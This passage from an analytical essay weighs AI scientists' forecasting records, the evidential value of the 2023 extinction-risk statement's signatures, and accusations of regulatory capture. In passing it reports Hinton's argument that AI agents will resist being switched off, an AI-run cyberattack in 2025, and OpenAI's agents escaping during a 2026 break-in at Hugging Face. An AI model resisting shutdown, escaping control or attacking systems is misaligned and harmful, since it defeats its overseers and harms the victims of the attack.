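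In the 2015 interview Ng also said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". His evidence was that translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read and still translated far worse than people. New ideas followed, especially network designs based on attention. But today's systems still learn by backpropagation, as they did in 2015, so whether the algorithms are "significantly" different is a matter of judgment. Ng also thought machines would become creative some day, perhaps in hundreds of years. The Navier–Stokes proof, which many people would call creative, came eleven years after the interview.

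Ng considered jobs the more serious problem. He expected machines to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had, and *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he made a similar prediction the following year. He gave no date, so the prediction cannot yet be proved wrong. But radiologists, whose work seemed unusually easy to automate, are in greater demand than ever. Ng also expected AI to take people's jobs, which weakens the case of people who cite Hinton's mistake about radiologists as a reason to prefer Ng's judgment.

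### What so few predictions can show

Even a fair sample of three or four predictions would be weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If one scientist gets 70 percent of such predictions right and another gets 50 percent, the better forecaster is only 2.7 times as likely to get three in a row right (0.343 against 0.125). None of the four scientists has a record of three correct predictions and no wrong ones.

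The sample is also biased, because people remember predictions selectively. A scientist who got 27 of 30 predictions right would still give critics three failures to quote. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, includes Hinton's remark about radiologists but omits his qualification that it might take ten years. It lists the prediction as closed, with a deadline of 2021. Its main evidence against him is that the number of radiologists has grown, but the sentence it quotes for the deadline is about whether deep learning would outperform them.

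The remark has also become a common example in arguments about other subjects. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cite it alongside a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Hinton's prediction was not about technologists. O'Donnell and Jones run training programmes for such jobs. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, uses Hinton's mistake to argue that AI makes workers more productive without eliminating their jobs. One occupation is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and even weaker evidence about whether AI could escape human control.

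Admirers also choose their examples selectively. They can cite Hinton's long defence of neural networks or LeCun's early support for self-supervised learning, and leave out Hinton's prediction about radiologists and LeCun's predictions about the limits of language models. A fair comparison would need every prediction that each scientist made over a fixed period, scored by people who did not know who had made it.

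Still, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all underestimated what systems trained on text would soon be able to do. Hinton also overestimated how quickly a new ability would change a profession. These errors are a reason to be wary when any of the scientists offers reassurance that a dangerous ability is far away, or predicts that society will change as soon as the ability exists. But the three underestimates were about the same technology, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than one would be.

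None of the settled predictions is about loss of control or extinction. They bear on how soon machines will have dangerous abilities, and hardly at all on whether those machines would seek power or whether people could stop them. LeCun could be wrong about every limit of language models and still be right that engineers will keep AI safe. Likewise, Hinton's error about hospitals does not refute his argument that agents will resist being switched off.

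### Admitting an error

Hinton and Bengio have admitted that they were wrong about the timing of human-level AI, and LeCun has admitted that the success of language models surprised him. An error is a reason to trust someone less on the same kind of question, whether or not they admit it. Someone who thought human-level AI was 50 years away and now thinks it is close may have overcorrected.

But admitting an error is a reason to trust them more than someone who made the same error and denies it. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds within months of seeing what the new language models could do, so their opinions evidently respond to evidence. LeCun's seem to as well, since he made an exception for mathematics and software, although only after AI had succeeded at both.

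According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton conceded in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he was wrong on timing but not on direction. Almost any failed forecaster can say this, because a prediction without a deadline can't be proven wrong. The defence is particularly weak for Hinton, since his warning about AI is urgent only if his timing is right.

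His June 2026 explanation was better because he acknowledged that he had not understood the demand for scans or the rest of a radiologist's job. He was less candid about where he had made the remark. He recalled it as "just a lecture at a hospital" and not a public statement, but he had also made it on stage at a conference, where someone filmed it.

In the same interview, Hinton predicted that AI will replace everyone who answers calls in call centres. He had learned to ask whether lower costs would increase demand, and he thought that here they would not. The interviewer objected that people who build such systems say AI handles the simple requests and leaves employees more time for the difficult ones. Hinton may be right this time, but he was again predicting the future of a job he had never done, and he gave no date.

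## How much many signatures prove, and whose interests they serve

If one scientist's record is weak evidence of how well he judges danger, the number of people who agree with him might be better evidence. More than 350 people had signed the 2023 statement by the day it came out. How much their signatures prove depends on how they came to agree, who didn't sign, and what they stood to gain.

### Adding up endorsements

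Suppose a listener gives the AI risk claim a 2 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 49. She thinks a certain scientist had a 60 percent chance of endorsing the claim if it is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. His endorsement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 49, or about 6 percent. If a second, equally reliable scientist reached the same view independently, the odds triple again to 9 to 49, or about 15 percent. If a third, equally reliable scientist then rejects the claim, with a likelihood ratio of one third, the probability returns to about 6 percent.

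These ratios are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how often scientists endorse true and false warnings of catastrophe. The lower ratio of 1.5 used earlier for Hinton is no less plausible.

Repeating the calculation for a long list gives absurd results. Ten independent endorsements, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the listener's confidence in the claim from 2 to 99.9 percent. With 350, the odds in favour of the claim would be more than 10^165 to 1. Nobody should be that sure of anything about the future, so either the signatories did not judge independently or the ratio for each signature is much lower than 3.

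### Shared teachers and shared evidence

Statisticians have a formula for judges who tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* equally reliable judges estimate some quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, the judges err independently. If *r* is 1, they all make the same error, so judges beyond the first add no information.

Call the variance of one judge's error *v*. The average of all *n* estimates then has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*, while the average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the group is worth:

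*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which notes that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". For 350 signatories, *m* is about 10 if *r* is 0.1 and about 2 if *r* is 0.5. More names would hardly help, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, so even a million signatures with a correlation of 0.1 would be worth no more than ten independent ones.

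The next table shows where a listener who starts at 2 percent would end up.

| Likelihood ratio of each endorsement | One endorsement | Worth two (350 names, *r* = 0.5) | Worth ten (350 names, *r* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3% | 4% | 54% |
| 3 | 6% | 15% | 99.9% |

The same list could therefore barely change her view or make her nearly certain, depending on two numbers that nobody knows. The calculation is also rough because the formula is for numerical estimates, and a signature shows only agreement.

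Experts in other fields often agree closely. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Broomell and Budescu, reports correlations between experts' opinions of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. When 13 managers and salespeople at Time magazine estimated its yearly sales of pages from the same five facts, the average correlation between their estimates was 0.60. These figures can't be used in the formula, which needs correlations between errors. Opinions can be correlated partly because good judges are all close to the truth.

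Broomell and Budescu trace agreement among experts to similar training, the same data and open discussion, and the signatories of the 2023 statement shared all three. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, had been Hinton's student. The Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that Bengio and Ian Goodfellow had written the standard textbook on deep learning, and that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had written the one on AI. All six men signed the statement. Of the first 50 signatories listed on the center's page, 20 worked at AI companies, 12 of them at OpenAI or Google.

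The signatories had also looked at much the same evidence. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had impressed both Hinton and Bengio, and presumably most of the others. If these models seemed closer to human intelligence than they were, many signatories would have made the same mistake.

The signatories also influenced one another, as the organisers had hoped. If a researcher signed because Hinton had, the signature adds nothing for someone who has already counted Hinton's. The list doesn't distinguish such signatures from those of researchers who had worried for years and added their own judgment by signing.

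Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, makes a similar complaint about the warnings from AI company employees that September. He accepts that the employees believe what they say, but observes that nearly everyone in the AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. This is a good reason not to count each employee's warning separately. It applies less well to Hinton and Bengio, who came to the subject after long careers in academic research.

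Researchers with a shared background can still disagree. LeCun has as much in common with Hinton and Bengio as almost anyone who signed, and Ng taught machine learning to Sam Altman at Stanford, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). If training and evidence determined a researcher's views, LeCun would have signed. The correlation among the signatories' errors is probably well above 0, but it can't be close to 1.

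By the same reasoning, a signatory from another field can add more than another deep learning researcher. Several signatories work on climate, pandemics or disarmament, and know from experience how governments respond to warnings. But most of them must have relied on AI scientists for the part of the claim about AI, so their judgments were only partly independent.

### People who did not sign

A list of signatories does not include the people who declined. Suppose there are 20,000 machine learning researchers, roughly as many as AI Impacts reached with its 2023 survey, and that 15 percent of them would sign a warning if the AI risk claim were true and 5 percent if it were false. That makes 3,000 willing signatories in the first case and 1,000 in the second, so an organiser who wants 350 names can find them either way. The length of the list then has a likelihood ratio of 1, even though a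 randomly chosen researcher's willingness to sign would have a ratio of 3.

To learn more from the list, one would have to know how many people the organisers asked. For a few small groups, though, the total is obvious. Two of the three deep learning laureates signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta did. These counts are more informative than the figure of 350, as long as one chooses the groups before looking at the names. The press release instead mentioned groups that made the list look good. It reported that the two most cited computer scientists had signed, but left out that one of the three deep learning laureates had not.

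Not signing is also weak evidence of a researcher's views. Some people dislike open letters, some have cautious employers, and others were never asked. Ng and LeCun count as dissenters because they explained why they disagreed, which most non-signers never did.

Surveys deal with this problem better, because sceptics can answer them too. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have more priority. In the 2023 survey, the median reached 10 percent for only one of three wordings of the question, so the newer figure could reflect rising worry or the choice of question. The answers are no more independent than the signatures, because the respondents read the same papers and use the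 same models.

Signatories may also disagree about what they signed. Two days after the 2023 statement came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed it but did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read it as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He regretted overlooking the word "extinction" and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

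Schneier also quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. This was a guess, as they had not polled the signatories, but the organisers had kept the text short so that people with such views could sign it. A longer text that gave a probability and a mechanism would have attracted fewer signatories, but each signature would have been stronger evidence. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares several such texts and finds that different ideas attracted different signatories.

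Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent could sincerely sign the 2023 statement, because a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is serious. A listener who puts the risk at 2 percent and learns that a signatory puts it at 1 percent has no reason to raise her estimate, and might lower it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Many critics think some of the signatories had a motive for alarming people. *Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. Safety rules can serve large companies in this way because paperwork, audits and licences cost them a small share of their revenue but could ruin a small competitor. The rules could be especially hard on developers of open models, who can't control what people do with a model once anyone can download it.

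Ng told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source software. He said lobbyists were using this fear as a weapon. In a statement to the Senate that December, which Constantin quotes, Ng warned of rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind the companies already at the top.

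LeCun accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "massive corporate lobbying", and predicted that a few companies would control AI if they succeeded. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* reports that Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture, listed present harms and misuse as risks alongside loss of control, and said he wanted to start the conversation before the danger was close. His denial is weak evidence, because a lobbyist would also have denied it.

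Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely, which did not fit a conspiracy of big companies. This point is weaker than it seemed, since he was retiring anyway, as he later told Zhao (2025). Still, a retired professor gains nothing from a rule that protects Google. LeCun apparently accepted this. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes him telling Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research and open models. According to VentureBeat, LeCun even thought that some technology executives were "genuinely worried" about existential risk, though he believed they were wrong.

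The critics make two different accusations, that the warnings are dishonest and that honest warnings lead to bad laws. The second, if true, is a reason to read bills carefully, but it has no bearing on whether AI could cause human extinction.

The accusation continued after the 2023 dispute. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a large cyberattack in which AI had done nearly all the work, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, and Nvidia, whose chips both open and closed developers use, also accused Anthropic of trying to capture regulators through fear. Amodei called open source a "red herring" in this dispute, because people who download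 a large language model still can't see how it works (Fortune (2025)).

Critics also suspect simpler motives. Ng still lists publicity among the industry's motives, but LeCun told Forlini that Altman and Amodei's talk of extinction was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Others, including Meredith Whittaker, think the companies want to distract people from present harms. Barrett (2026) calls the executives' warnings misdirection in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* and objects that they speak as if they were passive witnesses to a danger someone else should prevent.

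The companies' responses to actual laws are better evidence of their motives than their statements. If they had wanted regulation to keep out competitors, California's SB 1047 should have appealed to them, but OpenAI and Google opposed it. Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over its planned AI rules shortly before he signed the 2023 statement, though he soon softened his position, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. This record fits badly with a plan to capture regulators and better with the suspicion that executives prefer calling for regulation to obeying specific rules.

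In October 2026 Anthropic was offering members of Congress its own bill, which would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, dismisses the bill as "a bad joke". His complaint is nearly the opposite of LeCun's, because a law that rarely blocks a model won't keep many competitors out. Either kind of law could suit Anthropic, but people who accuse it of wanting both overly strict and overly weak rules need to explain which it wants.

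*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. Limits on the most capable systems would restrict these three companies first, but might also keep them in the lead if competitors had to stop at the same point.

### What the other side stands to gain

LeCun and Ng have interests too. When LeCun accused his competitors of lobbying, he was chief AI scientist at Meta, one of the largest companies to release its models openly. Meta stood to lose a great deal if governments restricted such releases. One of his reasons for not fearing language models is that he believes they will never amount to much, and investors who agree now have more reason to fund his company, AMI Labs. In 2026 he predicted a "big bubble explosion" for the established AI companies, according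 to Ground News' *Godfather of AI blasts Musk's xAI as 'failure'*.

Ng runs a fund that invests in AI companies, as well as businesses that teach people to use the technology. The cost of licences and audits would burden young companies most, and fewer people may pay for a course in a technology they expect to be banned. He held similar views about extinction in 2015, but he was working for Baidu then, so this does not rule out the influence of his interests.

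Many executives outside the leading AI laboratories have also played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover closer to hysterical than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos called them overhyped in 2018. Anyone who discounts executives' warnings as self-interested has the same reason to discount these reassurances.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded much of the advocacy by groups that spread the warnings. LeCun pointed out to Forlini that the foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic and sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Karnofsky also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Both Amodeis signed the 2023 statement. Because of these ties, the same warning from a company, a foundation and a nonprofit should not count as three separate sources, though the ties do not show that Anthropic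 directed the foundation's grants.

Donors usually choose people who already agree with them, so the money probably changed few minds. But it paid for staff who draft statements and collect signatures. Researchers who think the danger is imaginary have less reason to organise and fewer donors to fund them. Funding therefore adds to the selection problem, because it can make one side's list longer without making anyone on it more likely to be right.

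Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, proposes a test of the advocates' sincerity. He argues that if they really believed catastrophe was likely, they would sacrifice some of their other preferences to prevent it. It is reasonable to ask this of anyone who calls a danger a global priority, but sincere advocates could fail the test because they disagree with him about which policies would help.

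### How much an interest takes away

An interest lowers the likelihood ratio because it gives a person a reason to endorse the claim whether or not it is true. The scientist in the first example had a 60 percent chance of endorsing the claim if it were true and a 20 percent chance if it were false. Suppose an AI executive judges the question equally well, but also has a 50 percent chance of signing for his company's benefit whatever he thinks. His chance of signing is then 80 percent if the claim is true (50 plus half of 60) and 60 percent if it is false (50 plus half of 20). The ratio falls from 3 to 1.33, so his signature raises a listener's probability that the claim is true from 2 percent to less than 3 percent, while the scientist's would raise it to 6 percent.

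If the chance of a self-interested signature is 90 percent, the ratio is 1.04 and his signature is almost no evidence of the danger. However strong the motive, the ratio in this example never falls below 1. People who hear that a company profits from a warning should therefore go back, at most, to what they believed before they heard the warning, though they sometimes conclude that the danger is invented.

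The same discount applies to a sceptic. If LeCun's rejection of the claim would otherwise have a ratio of one third, but there was a 50 percent chance that he would have rejected it anyway for Meta's sake, the ratio rises to 0.75. A listener who thought the claim 2 percent likely would then drop to 1.5 percent instead of 0.7 percent.

One way around the problem, which Alexander relies on heavily, is to look at what people said before they had the interest. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei had a long recorded conversation with Yudkowsky and others in which he discussed the risk that superintelligence could destroy humanity. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign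 a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

This is strong evidence that Amodei and Altman did not invent the warning to protect their companies. It does not show that their motives stayed the same once they had investors, and it shows even less about whether they are right. The agreement among the heads of three leading AI companies who signed is also partly a result of selection. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded by people who already thought AI might be extremely dangerous and wanted to develop it more safely than others would, so to some extent they run AI companies because they were worried.

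A person's interests matter much less when they give an argument that others can check. Hinton's point that identical digital networks can pool what they learn would be just as good if Google had paid him to make it. Ng's investments likewise don't affect the multiplication behind his estimate of 1 in 10 million. Either man's motives are a reason to look harder for a mistake, but they don't show that there is one.

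Some evidence, however, is available only to the companies. When Anthropic described how its own model was used in the 2025 cyberattack, outsiders had to take much of the account on trust. Anthropic's interest in regulation was therefore a fair reason for doubt, as LeCun said, though not proof that the report was wrong. Outsiders don't have to rely on OpenAI's word that its agents escaped in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because another company was the victim and the United Nations panel examined what had happened.
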